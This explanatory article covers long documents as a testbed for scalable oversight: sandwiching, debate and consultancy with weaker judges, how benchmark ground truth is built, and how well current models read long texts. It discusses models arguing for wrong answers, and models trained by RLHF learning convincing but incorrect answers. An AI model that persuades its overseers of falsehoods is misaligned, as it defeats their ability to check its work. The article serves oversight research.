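# Long documents as a test of supervising AI models that read more than their evaluators can

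## What are long documents meant to stand in for?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read far more text than the people who have to check their answers. AI safety researchers use this gap as a small-scale version of the harder problem of supervising AI systems that outperform people at most things. In a typical experiment, a model reads a long document, and a person or weaker model that has not read it must decide whether the first model's answer is right.

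Suppose a company is about to buy a competitor whose contracts total a million tokens. A token, the unit of text that a language model processes, averages about three quarters of an English word. The buyer wants to know whether any of the contracts lets a customer cancel once the competitor is sold. A model reads all the contracts and answers that none of them does, and the manager who must approve this answer has an hour to check it.

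The manager cannot read everything. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, so the pile's million tokens hold between 600,000 and 800,000 words. At three quarters of a word per token, the total is 750,000. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, estimate that a story of about 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, or 167 to 333 words a minute. At 250 words a minute, which is the middle of that range and probably generous for contracts, the pile takes 50 hours. In one hour the manager reads 15,000 words, or 2% of it. If a single clause grants the right to cancel, a random sample of that size has a 98% chance of missing it. Having the model read the whole pile costs eight dollars at the price per million input tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

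A current model can ordinarily take in about a million tokens of text at once, a limit called its context window. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million-token window for all four of the company's latest models, from the cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 with a window of the same size, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, but at most 922,000 can be input, so a million tokens of documents would not fit. Before Gemini 1.5 Pro introduced the million-token window in early 2024, Google's Gemini models took at most 32,000 tokens, which a person would need about an hour and a half to read. Google's *What is a long context window?* also mentions successful research tests with 10 million tokens, which would take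 a person 500 hours to read.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwich

The manager's difficulty is a mild case of the problem of scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use the term for supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that remains reliable after models have become broadly as good as people. The problem matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, they will reward both alike, and the model will learn to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

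Supervising models that outperform their evaluators is hard to study experimentally. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues noted that no system yet exceeded people across the board, so elaborate supervision methods were often unnecessary and cumbersome. For most tasks, a competent person could check the work. Models have become far stronger since, which brings another obstacle closer. Testing a supervision method requires someone who knows the right answers. If a model outperforms everyone on a task and no automatic check exists, nobody can tell whether the supervisors were right.

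In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this, known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group understands the task and wants to do it well but lacks some knowledge or skill, and has to get reliable work out of the model anyway. The model has most of the ability the task requires, but nobody can count on it to apply that ability as asked. The experts, who are better than the model, only evaluate the result at the end. Cotra required them to be "completely and totally absent from the training process". In the version that Bowman and colleagues describe, even written material that the experts produced beforehand is off limits.

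Cotra's own example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had learned from a great deal of medical text, but by default it continued a conversation as a random internet user might. The challenge was for people with no medical training to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting clinicians or textbooks. They might, for instance, ask the same question in many different ways and accept only the answers that stay the same and come with consistent reasons. Bowman and colleagues mention this tactic but say it isn't guaranteed to work. Once the non-experts are satisfied, clinicians examine the model's advice. If it is bad, the researchers change the method and start over. The aim is a method so dependable that people could use it correctly the first time on a task where no expert exists to catch their mistakes.

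For this kind of experiment, Cotra wanted tasks with no automatic score, where the training signal has to come from people's judgment and that judgment may be wrong. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, does not qualify. It probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good, but the rules of Go determine who wins, so training needs no human opinion about the moves.

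Recruiting two groups of people is inconvenient, and experts are expensive. Someone replying to Cotra's post suggested a shortcut: take people who could do the task, and give them too little time or withhold some of the relevant facts. Long documents suit this well because almost anyone who reads English can serve as the non-expert with five minutes and as the expert with an afternoon. The researchers know exactly what the non-expert is missing (the unread pages), and they can widen the gap by adding pages or reducing the time. Bowman and colleagues simplified the setup further by using questions that already had accepted answers, so they didn't need experts for marking. As a result, they could no longer measure how well a careful expert would have done with the same model.

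### Missing text and missing ability

In this research, the judge is the person or weaker model that must decide whether an answer is right. A judge can be at a disadvantage to the model in two ways. In an information asymmetry, the model has text that the judge has not read but could understand. In a capability asymmetry, the model reasons better or knows more than the judge, even when both have the same text. If the judge's mistakes go away when it is given the whole text and unlimited time, the judge lacked information.

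The manager with an hour has an information problem. Suppose instead that the contracts are four pages long. The manager reads every word, but whether a certain clause applies depends on how courts have interpreted the phrase "change of control", so spending more hours on those pages will not help. Another reply to Cotra's post compares sandwiching to this kind of situation, in which a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but doesn't know the law works with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter warned that although people have had this problem for centuries, an owner who also knew the law would usually still end up with a much better contract.

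Real piles of contracts tend to involve both gaps at once, which is one reason to want experiments that separate them. (There is also an argument that scarce human time is itself the central difficulty in overseeing AI. On that view a long document is an instance of the problem and needs no defence as a stand-in for it.)

### Timed judges and hidden texts

Experimenters create the information gap in one of two ways. In a timed design, the judge may look at the text but has too little time to read it all. Bowman and colleagues used this design with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Their participants had five minutes per question and could consult a chat assistant. At 250 words a minute, they could read 1,250 words in that time, or about a quarter of the story. This gap is much smaller than the manager's, since the researchers would have had to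 stop participants after 24 seconds to limit them to 2% of the story.

In a hidden-text design, the judge sees only the passages of the text that the models quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used this design for three sets of questions about articles. The judges were also language models, used instead of people to save money and time. A tool checked whether each quoted passage appeared in the article and showed the judge the result. A model arguing for a wrong answer could therefore quote selectively, but could not pass off an invented sentence as real.

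What the judge sees depends on how researchers use the stronger model. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. Researchers hope that each model will expose the other's errors, so that telling the truth is the best way to win in the long run. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Kenton and colleagues assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time to imitate a worst case of RLHF, in which human raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. This form of consultancy serves only as a baseline, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it is a fairly weak one, because a judge who trusts the consultant completely will be wrong half of the time.

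The design affects how much the judge depends on the models. A judge with the story open can check the lines around a suspicious passage. When the judge sees only quotations, leaving things out becomes a more effective tactic for the side that is wrong. The manager's situation is closer to the timed design, but that design depends on how fast each participant reads and searches, which varies more than one might expect.

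### When the stand-in is a fair one

The judge must fail when working alone. Bowman and colleagues had five participants on the timed story questions, and one of them scored 89% alone, against 49% for the others and above the model's best result. The model had nothing to add, so the researchers left this participant out of the results. They did the same on their other task, a set of specialised exam questions, with a participant who had scored 84% alone against 57% for the others. The exclusions follow from the logic of sandwiching, but the researchers made them after seeing the scores, and four people per task remained. The size of the gap in that experiment therefore partly reflects a decision about whom to count.

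When the text is hidden, a judge can't find the answer by reading quickly, but may already know it or guess it from the wording of the question. Kenton and colleagues check for this by asking the judge each question with no article and no help. Their questions have two options, so a score well above the 50% expected from blind guessing reflects what the judge already knew or could infer. They note that one of their three question sets, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, may not require the article. They also test the judge with the full article, which shows how much of the gap is due to the missing text.

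The model must have the ability that the judge lacks. The size of its context window measures how much text it accepts, not how well it connects a definition on page 3 with an exception on page 900. If the model has misunderstood the contracts, a good method of supervision might help the manager notice, but no method can draw out a correct answer that the model does not have. Bowman and colleagues consider a model capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as showing it a few good examples or training it a little further on good data, makes it do well. They consider it misaligned on that task if it is capable in this sense but does badly when simply asked. We learn little from an experiment with an incapable model about supervising systems that could give the right answer but do not.

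Finally, a method's success or failure with unread text must carry over to cases where the judge lacks ability rather than time. This condition is the hardest to establish, and most doubts about long documents come down to it. There is some reason for optimism, because a judge who lacks time and one who lacks ability are both unable to redo the model's work. Both have to choose a few claims to examine and decide how far to trust the rest, so a method that makes true answers easier to defend than false ones could help either of them. But evidence in a text is often easier to recognize than an error in reasoning. A judge who is shown the right page can see that a clause is there, whereas the same judge may read a bad step in a long proof without noticing the error.

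Kenton and colleagues make a related complaint about earlier debate experiments, nearly all of which relied on hidden text. They argue that the lasting differences between people and superhuman systems will probably include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should ideally test those gaps too. Their own study uses two versions of GPQA, a collection of very difficult science questions. In one, only the arguing models can see an article that explains the answer. In the other, nobody has an article, so the judge lacks scientific knowledge rather than a text. If a method helped only when the models had an article to quote, it would be a way of passing on text, and there would be little reason to expect it to help a judge supervise a model that reasons better than the judge does.

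## How is the right answer known when the evaluator has not read the text?

To score a judge's decisions, experimenters need the ground truth, which is the answer they accept as correct. In the contract example, it depends on a million tokens of text that the manager has mostly not read, so it has to come from someone else who has read the contracts or written them.

### Readers with no time limit

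The most direct method is to pay people to read everything. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this for 381 passages in *QuALITY*, the source of Bowman and colleagues' story questions. About three quarters of the passages are fiction from the free online library Project Gutenberg, and most of the rest are articles from the magazine Slate. The passages average 5,159 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks).

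Two writers read each passage in full, and each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Most of the 22 writers had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Three or five other people then read the same passage with no time limit, answered the questions and noted whether each question had a single best answer. This took them 50 to 60 minutes. The answer chosen by a majority of the writer and these readers counted as correct. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that had no clear majority answer or that most readers considered ambiguous or unanswerable, and kept 6,737 of 7,620.

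A separate check tested whether people could answer the questions without reading the passage carefully. Five people per question first saw the question and its options. They then had 40 seconds with the passage, which they could search for keywords, and 5 more seconds to choose. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 167 words in 40 seconds. On 49.9% of the questions in the final set, most of the five chose wrongly. This is evidence that people who skimmed and searched often could not answer questions that careful readers could, which is the gap a timed design needs.

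Untimed readers also make mistakes. Three people new to the passages answered 367 of the questions, and their majority vote matched the accepted answer 93.5% of the time, or 89.1% on the half that the hurried readers had got wrong. These figures do not separate mismatches caused by careless reading from those caused by bad labels. The best model in 2021 scored 55.4%, working from about 300 words of excerpts because it could not process a whole passage.

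Relatively few QuALITY questions depend on the whole passage. Even for the hard half, readers judged only 26.1% of the time that answering required a third of the passage or more. When Pang and colleagues used the correct answer to search for excerpts, the best model's accuracy rose to 78.3% on the questions they used for development. A judge who sees the right paragraph can therefore often settle a QuALITY question, but would be much less likely to settle a question about how the parts of a 900-page document relate to each other.

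The collection cost $9.10 per question, with the expense of the discarded questions included, or about $61,000 in total.

### Readers who already know the book

A 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, and several people would have to read each one. Two research teams with some members in common avoided paying for this reading by hiring people who had already read a recent novel in their own time.

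For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 such readers and used 26 of the books they had read, all published in 2023 or 2024. Five models summarised the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked which claims were faithful to the book and looked for quotations to support their verdicts. They spent about 11 hours on each book and earned $200 per book, $5,200 in total. The study did not have to pay for the original reading, but checking the claims took longer than rereading the book would have.

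About 70% of the claims in summaries by Mixtral, an open model, were faithful, compared with 90% for Claude 3 Opus. Some readers reported that they could tell immediately whether a claim was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it. Readers cited no evidence for 107 claims. One said that an accurate citation for a claim about the author's style would be the whole book. This difficulty is a problem for hidden-text designs because they depend on quotations.

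Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the readers with models. The best, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its context window, had an F1 score of 58.2 at identifying unfaithful claims, where 100 means catching all of them with no false alarms. In early 2024, people who knew the book were still the only dependable source of correct answers.

In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) had people write claims about novels they had read. Their test, NoCha, consists of 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, all but four published in 2023 or 2024. One claim in each pair is true, and the other gives false information about the same event or character. An example on NoCha's website is about whether a character called Nusis can work out what type of portal a certain key opens. She cannot, because the "key" is actually a cure for poisoning. The model receives the whole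 book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

NoCha cost $3,330 to build. In a sample of 121 pairs, 47.9% required reasoning over the entire book, and only 12.4% could be settled from a sentence or two. GPT-4o, the best model in mid-2024, got 55.8% of the pairs right. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for books they had read, and found errors in 17% to 66% of those that accompanied a correct label, depending on the model. An experiment in which the judge relies on such explanations would therefore need ground truth for the explanations as well as the labels.

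Both teams chose new books because these were unlikely to be in the models' training data, but this protection weakens as newer models are released. A novel from 2023, along with its reviews and plot summaries, may well be in the training data of a model released in 2026. A higher score on the same 67 books would therefore be hard to interpret now, and the scores from 2024 don't show how well current models perform. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the test private, partly so that developers cannot train on it, and planned to add newer books.

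The method also depends on what people read for pleasure, which does not include large sets of supplier contracts. NoCha's longest book has 336,000 tokens, about a third of a current context window.

### Experts who bring their own documents

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of documents in *LongBench v2*. They asked 97 students and graduates of leading universities to upload texts they had read or used themselves. Each contributor wrote a four-option question about the text and supplied the answer and the evidence for it. Three models attempted the question, and if all three answered correctly, the contributor had to make it harder. One of 24 expert reviewers then tried to answer it using search tools and checked the contributor's answer. If the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question also went back for revision.

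The resulting 503 questions cover reports, legal documents, novels, computer code and tables. The median text has 54,000 words and the longest about 2 million. Collecting the questions took more than two months and cost 100,000 yuan, or about 200 yuan per question.

The reviewers answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Researchers usually compare models' scores with this figure, but the reviewers worked quickly. After 15 minutes, long enough to read 3,750 words or 7% of the median text, they could reply that they did not know the answer. They were paid a flat 25 yuan per question, which gave them little reason to spend longer. On questions about several academic papers at once, their median time was about six minutes and their accuracy was 22%, worse than guessing. The three-minute rule also removed questions that they had found easy. The 53.7% is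 best understood as the score of a judge working alone under time pressure. An expert with a free day for each question would presumably do much better.

Models outscored the hurried experts in 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads LongBench v2's own leaderboard with 63.3%, though the newest entries there are from July 2025. In February 2026, Alibaba Cloud reported 68.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 63.2% for its own Qwen3.5 and 54.5% for GPT-5.2. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), published in August with a new Korean model, lists 64.6% for Qwen3.5 and 63.8% for GLM-5.1. Gaps of a point or two between models mean little, because the standard error of a score on 503 questions is about two points.

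Scores for the most recent models are scarce. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) audits the published results of four major releases and finds a LongBench v2 score for only one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That score is for the base model, an earlier stage of the model that customers use.

### Why the longest tests use planted facts

Suppose Pang and colleagues had applied their procedure to the million tokens of contracts, which take 50 hours to read. They paid their writers about $21 an hour and their untimed readers about $16. For two writers and three readers, the reading alone would cost roughly $4,500, or $225 per question for a set of 20.

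Bai and colleagues faced the same difficulty. They paid contributors a bonus for texts of more than 128,000 words, but let reviewers give up after 15 minutes whatever the length. For the longest texts, the ground truth therefore rests largely on one contributor and the evidence they cite. That may be enough for a question about what a particular clause means, but it is weaker support for an answer like the one the manager received, because no quotation can prove that a clause is missing from the whole pile.

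Testers can know the answer without reading the text if they write the answer into it themselves. In a needle test, they plant a fact in a long text, such as a clause that lets one customer cancel a contract, and the model must find it. Preparing a million tokens this way takes hardly more work than preparing a thousand. But planting the clause only guarantees that the text contains at least one such clause. To be certain there are no others, the testers must have read the original contracts or generated all of them.

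Questions about planted facts are rather artificial. Karpinska and colleagues point out that the planted sentence is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find, and that the evidence can never be more complex than the sentence itself. GPT-4 Turbo found such sentences every time but scored 40.2% on NoCha. Planted facts have a further drawback in an oversight experiment, because a judge who has seen the planted sentence has almost nothing left to decide.

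A model can write more natural questions if it has a shortcut that the tested model lacks. In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a model encyclopedia summaries of 103 novels along with matching excerpts from the books, and had it write questions and answers. Another model checked the answers by searching the web. The novels average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese, and nobody has to read them. But questions made this way tend to stay close to what a summary contains. Models scored lower on NoCha than on claims that *CLIPPER* (2025) generated from book outlines, probably because NoCha's human writers ask about details that outlines often omit.

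In *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used models to draft questions and answers about texts of up to 256,000 tokens, because they considered fully manual work too expensive and too mentally demanding at extreme lengths. The models also explained how they had arrived at the drafts, which people then checked and corrected. Two annotators independently reviewed each answer, with the predictions of five models for comparison, and a further expert stepped in if either saw a problem.

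This is a sensible way to build a test of reading, but it is somewhat circular as a basis for studying oversight, because the people who establish the ground truth are themselves approving a model's answer about a long text while looking at the model's explanation. If they accept a wrong answer because the explanation is convincing, that answer is recorded as correct.

### Wrong labels and remembered answers

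Spot checks of these tests suggest that roughly 3% to 5% of labels are wrong. For NoCha, other people who had read the same novels agreed with 148 of 152 labels. Bai and colleagues judged 68 of 70 answers in LongBench v2 to be completely correct. Chen and colleagues judged 97.3% of 300 answers correct, and Du and colleagues judged 95 of 100 questions correct. These samples are small, and two errors in 70 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.3% to 10%.

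Label errors on this scale hardly matter if a supervision method raises a judge's accuracy from 50% to 75%. But when two methods both raise it above 95%, one may score higher only because it agrees more often with the faulty labels.

Even a correct label can be a problem if a model can reach it without the text. The best model on QuALITY answered 43.3% of the questions correctly from the questions and options alone, well above the 25% expected from guessing. On LongBench v2, GPT-4o scored 33.1% without the documents, and 40.0% on questions about a single document, some of which it had probably seen in training. In *MGAL* (2026), which uses documents in several languages, average accuracy falls from 73% with the document to 31% without it. Even without the document, models give the right year for a well-known malaria target. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a model with no access to the text answered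 44.1% of questions about literature correctly. Disguising a famous book does not reliably prevent this. GPT-4 Turbo recognised the original novels when Karpinska and colleagues showed it excerpts in which another team had swapped the main names.

The usual remedy is to put every question to several models without the text and remove the questions they answer correctly. *RECON* (2026), a test based on case files, dropped a question if at least two of three models answered it correctly, which left 1,414 of 1,604 questions. Du and colleagues were stricter and dropped any question that even one of four models could answer, which was the main reason their collection shrank from 11,584 questions to 1,124.

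Such a filter works only for the models used in it. A newer model may have memorized more of the same books, and any text it has memorized is not hidden from it when it serves as the judge in a hidden-text experiment. Experimenters therefore have to repeat Kenton and colleagues' no-article check whenever they change the judge.

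## Do current models understand the long texts they take in?

Hiding a text from the judge gives the model an advantage only if the model has understood the text. The best current models find a single planted fact in a million tokens almost every time. They are less reliable when an answer depends on hundreds of passages, although scores on some such questions rose quickly during 2026.

### Finding one fact

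Greg Kamradt published the best-known needle test in 2023. He took essays by the investor Paul Graham and inserted the claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then gave a model the whole text and asked it what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. Another model graded the answer against the planted sentence. Kamradt repeated this with texts of different lengths and moved the sentence step by step from the beginning to the end. The scores form a grid that shows where in a text the model misses the sentence. Later testers often plant a random number instead, because a program can then grade the answer by checking for the right digits.

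*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes such tasks as local, meaning that a model can ignore the rest of the text once it has found the right spot. Models such as GPT-4 Turbo already passed the basic test every time, so testers looked for harder versions.

*RULER* (2024), by Hsieh and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia, has 13 tasks. Eight are needle tests, some with several needles and some with many decoys. A text might contain hundreds of sentences that each assign a number to a different word, and the model must give the number for one of those words. In the other five tasks, the model traces a value through a chain of variables, names the most frequent words in a list, or answers questions from a few relevant paragraphs among many irrelevant ones. Only about half of the models tested in 2024 coped with texts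 of 32,000 tokens.

In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave these tasks to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that has since had several successors. It scored 95.4% on texts of both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens, losing the equivalent of about three of the 65 questions at each length. Sandlund considers RULER largely saturated, meaning the leading models score too close to the maximum to distinguish them by their results.

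RULER's average can also hide a serious weakness, because a model with perfect needle scores would average 62% even if it failed every other task. Sandlund trained a small model to read 8,000 tokens at a time and pass the rest of the text to copies of itself. At 320,000 tokens, it averaged 85.8% and answered every needle question correctly, but it scored only 18% at naming the most common words, a task for which it had learned a shortcut that loses information.

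Planting needles that look alike also makes the search harder. In multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), the text is a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for pieces of writing such as poems and essays. The same request, say for a poem about tapirs, may appear eight times, and the model must reproduce the sixth poem, so it has to track order as well as topic. On this eight-needle version, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This test too leaves little room for improvement.

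In Kamradt's test, the question repeats words from the planted sentence, so a model can succeed by matching phrases. Modarressi and colleagues removed this help in *NoLiMa* (2025). In one of their examples, the text mentions that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The text never mentions Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half of their scores on very short texts. GPT-4o's score fell less than most, but it still dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do. The same difficulty is common in real documents. For example, a contract can let a customer leave "if the supplier's shares pass to a third party" without using the words "cancel" or "sale".

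Real collections also contain many passages that are nearly relevant. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, gave models up to 10,000 short documents at once, about a million tokens, and asked which one best answered a search query. They filled the collection with close matches that a search model had picked for each query. MSA-4B, a research model with near-perfect needle scores, chose the right document for 93.8% of web search queries when there were 500 documents, but for 16.0% when there were 10,000.

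Gollapudi and colleagues' own model, BlockSearch, fell even further, from 95.8% to 0.2%. They traced the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier text when it produces the next token. The weights are scaled to add up to one, so each added irrelevant document reduces the relevant document's share. If the relevant document counts a thousand times as much as any other before scaling, it receives 67% of the total weight among 500 documents but only 9% among 10,000. In one layer of BlockSearch, the relevant document's share of the output dropped from 0.91 to 0.01.

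Parts of the attention mechanism still singled out the right document more often than the model named it. Gollapudi and colleagues therefore made attention more selective as the collection grew and limited how many documents some layers could consider. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. A conventional search model trained from the same starting point reached 20.2%, so the close matches were hard for it too. Both BlockSearch, with 0.6 billion parameters, and MSA-4B, about seven times larger, are small models. Leading models may not fail in the same way, but a perfect needle score does not guarantee good retrieval.

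### Combining many passages

In a synthesis task, the model has to give an answer that no single passage contains. *Oolong* (Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) creates such tasks by joining many short items from existing collections into long documents. A document might consist of text messages that people had already labeled as spam or ordinary. The model doesn't see these labels, so it has to classify each message itself and then answer a question about all of them, such as how many are spam, which user sent the most spam, or whether spam became more common after a certain date.

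Sandlund also tested GPT-5.4 on this task. Its score fell from 71.8% at 10,000 tokens to 60.0% at 40,000 and 47.9% at 320,000. Random guessing would score 16.1%. Each length had only 30 questions, so any one score could easily be off by nine points, but the scores fell fairly steadily across the six lengths tested. The model's RULER score hardly changed over the same range. Sandlund suggests that the number of items to track can become more than a single model can handle.

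OpenAI's GraphWalks (2025) tests whether a model can follow links. The text lists the connections in a large network, such as point a91f leading to point 3c07. The model might have to name every point exactly three steps from a given start. To do so, it collects the points one step away, looks up where each of them leads, and repeats this, a method called breadth-first search. If it misses a connection at the first step, it may miss every point beyond it. If each document described only one parent and its subsidiary, the company buyer would face a similar task in working out which firms the competitor controls through exactly two layers of subsidiaries.

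GraphWalks uses an F1 score, which falls when the model leaves out correct points or adds wrong ones. Google DeepMind lists results for breadth-first search in texts of 256,000 to a million tokens. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu announced on 28 October (*Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026), scores 96.2%. The earlier Gemini 4 Argon scores 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%. Of these models, only Gemini 4 Carbon has nearly saturated the test. Progress has been fast. GPT-5.5 scores only 45.4% on LLM Stats' leaderboard *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, even though the texts there can be as short as 128,000 tokens.

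Scores from different publishers are hard to compare. According to the website Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1% at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at a million in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable and Mythos as the same model with different safeguards, so the 65.0% that Google reports for the newer Fable 5.1 is surprisingly low. The most likely explanation is a difference in settings, such as how long the model may reason before answering.

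Anthropic's tests also included an easier GraphWalks task, in which the model only has to list the points that lead directly to a given point. Mythos 5 scored 97.5% on this task at a million tokens, according to Agentpedia. It could find the relevant connections in a text that long, and most of its lost marks came from tasks where it had to use them in several successive steps.

Oolong and GraphWalks become harder in several ways at once as the text grows. Jain and Velingker designed PredicateLongBench, published in July 2026, to separate these effects. In the basic version, a model receives about 26,000 random strings of letters (128,000 tokens) and must find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. With ordinary words, "amber, basin, cedar, delta, ember" would be such a run. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over 100 attempts, with each model at its high reasoning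 setting.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find five strings in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest alphabetical run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find five, with eight near misses scattered through the text | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find five, with the near misses grouped around the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The near misses are runs with two neighbouring strings swapped, as in "amber, cedar, basin, delta, ember". Scattering eight of them is enough to make every model fail. When they are next to the right answer, the models do at least as well as without them. Jain and Velingker suspect that the group stands out, so the model can find that region easily and compare the candidates.

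Models also score lower when the task requires more computation. When each string only had to meet a condition of its own, such as containing certain letters, GPT-5.4 found the right run of strings 95% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 93%. When the models had to compare neighbouring strings for alphabetical order, their scores fell to 62% and 43%.

Another variant changes only the wording of the question, asking the model to return all the runs that meet the conditions instead of any one of them. The text still contains exactly one such run, so the correct answer stays the same, but the model now has to rule out the rest of the text. Gemini's score fell from 93% to 59%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 95% to 93%.

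These results partly reflect a limit on how much the models could write. They had 16,000 tokens for their reasoning and answer together, and running out was the main cause of failure. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 solved the basic task 92% of the time instead of 62%. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gives an extreme example from school mathematics, where raising the limit from 8 to 1,024 tokens raised one model's score from 0.08% to 93.18%. But when Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, fitting 60,000 of them into a text of the same length, 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10% even with the larger limit. The number of tokens in a text is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to search.

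Near misses also lowered scores less in real text. When Jain and Velingker used words from LongBench v2's documents, scattered near misses lowered Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49% and did not change GPT-5.4's 36%. Newer models have replaced all three in the table, and any of them could solve these puzzles with a short program if allowed to run one. PredicateLongBench helps show what makes unaided reading hard, but its scores are not an upper limit on what current systems can do with a document.

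### Why needle scores predict so little

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared 59 models on seven kinds of long-text task, using texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Needle tests did not reliably predict how well a model would do at practical tasks such as summarising or answering with citations, partly because of saturation. If nearly every model finds the needle, their scores are too similar to show which models write much better summaries. Performance on one kind of task was also often a weak guide to performance on another.

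In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024), Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues object to grouping tasks together just because their inputs are long. They distinguish two things that make such tasks difficult, which they call scope and diffusion. Scope is how much of the text the answer requires. Diffusion is how hard that information is to find and extract, which depends partly on how scattered it is.

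Goldman and colleagues argue that tests have neglected tasks that require a lot of information that is also hard to find. In the contracts, one such task is counting the customers who could in practice leave after a sale, because the right to leave may appear in a termination clause, a definition or an amendment. Adding up the annual fees also requires a lot of information, but it is easy to find because the fees are printed at the top of every contract. Finding one customer's right to cancel requires little information. It is easy if the contract has a clause headed "Cancellation after sale", and much harder if the right depends on a definition on page 3 and an exception on page 900.

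Padding a needle test with more text makes the needle somewhat harder to find but doesn't increase how much information the answer requires. So a model can score 100% on MRCR at half a million tokens without showing that it could count anything across those tokens.

### What it costs to check the answer

The distinction matters for oversight because once a model has pointed to the relevant passages, the judge no longer has to search for them but still has to read them all. Scattered information is therefore mainly a problem for the model, while a large amount of necessary information is a problem for the judge too.

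Suppose the buyer's million tokens consist of 400 contracts. At the reading speed of 250 words a minute used earlier, an average contract takes seven and a half minutes and a 500-word page takes two. If the model reports that a particular contract lets the customer cancel and cites the page, the manager can confirm in two minutes that the clause exists. It takes less than six more minutes to read the rest of the contract in case another clause removes the right.

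Now suppose the model answers that 37 of the 400 contracts contain such a right. Reading the 37 cited pages takes 74 minutes, already more than the manager's hour. If those pages support the answer, the manager knows that at least 37 contracts contain the right. To be sure that no others do, the manager must read the remaining 363 contracts, which takes about 45 hours. The answer "none", which the model gave in the original example, takes the longest to confirm, because the manager must spend the full 50 hours reading all the contracts.

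Needle tests therefore measure reading ability but pose almost no oversight problem. Even with NoLiMa, a judge who is shown the planted sentence only has to know or look up where the Semper Opera House is. MRCR requires slightly more work, since the judge must confirm that the poem is the sixth of its kind, but searching for the wording of the request would locate all eight. The original needle test also has no questions about missing facts, so it leaves out the case that takes the most work to check.

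Synthesis tasks pose an oversight problem, but some do so only for a judge without a computer. In PredicateLongBench, for example, anyone can see that five strings are in alphabetical order, but to confirm that this is the longest run, a person would have to go through all 26,000 strings. A program does this in a fraction of a second. The same applies to GraphWalks. Testers like these tasks because a program can generate the text and work out the correct answer, but the judge could use a similar program to check the model's answer.

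Oolong is more promising for oversight experiments. No simple program can reliably decide whether a message is spam, so a judge has to read the messages or trust someone who has. The experimenters still know the accepted answer because people labelled the messages beforehand. Counting contracts is a similar task, except that each contract takes minutes to classify and may require legal judgment.

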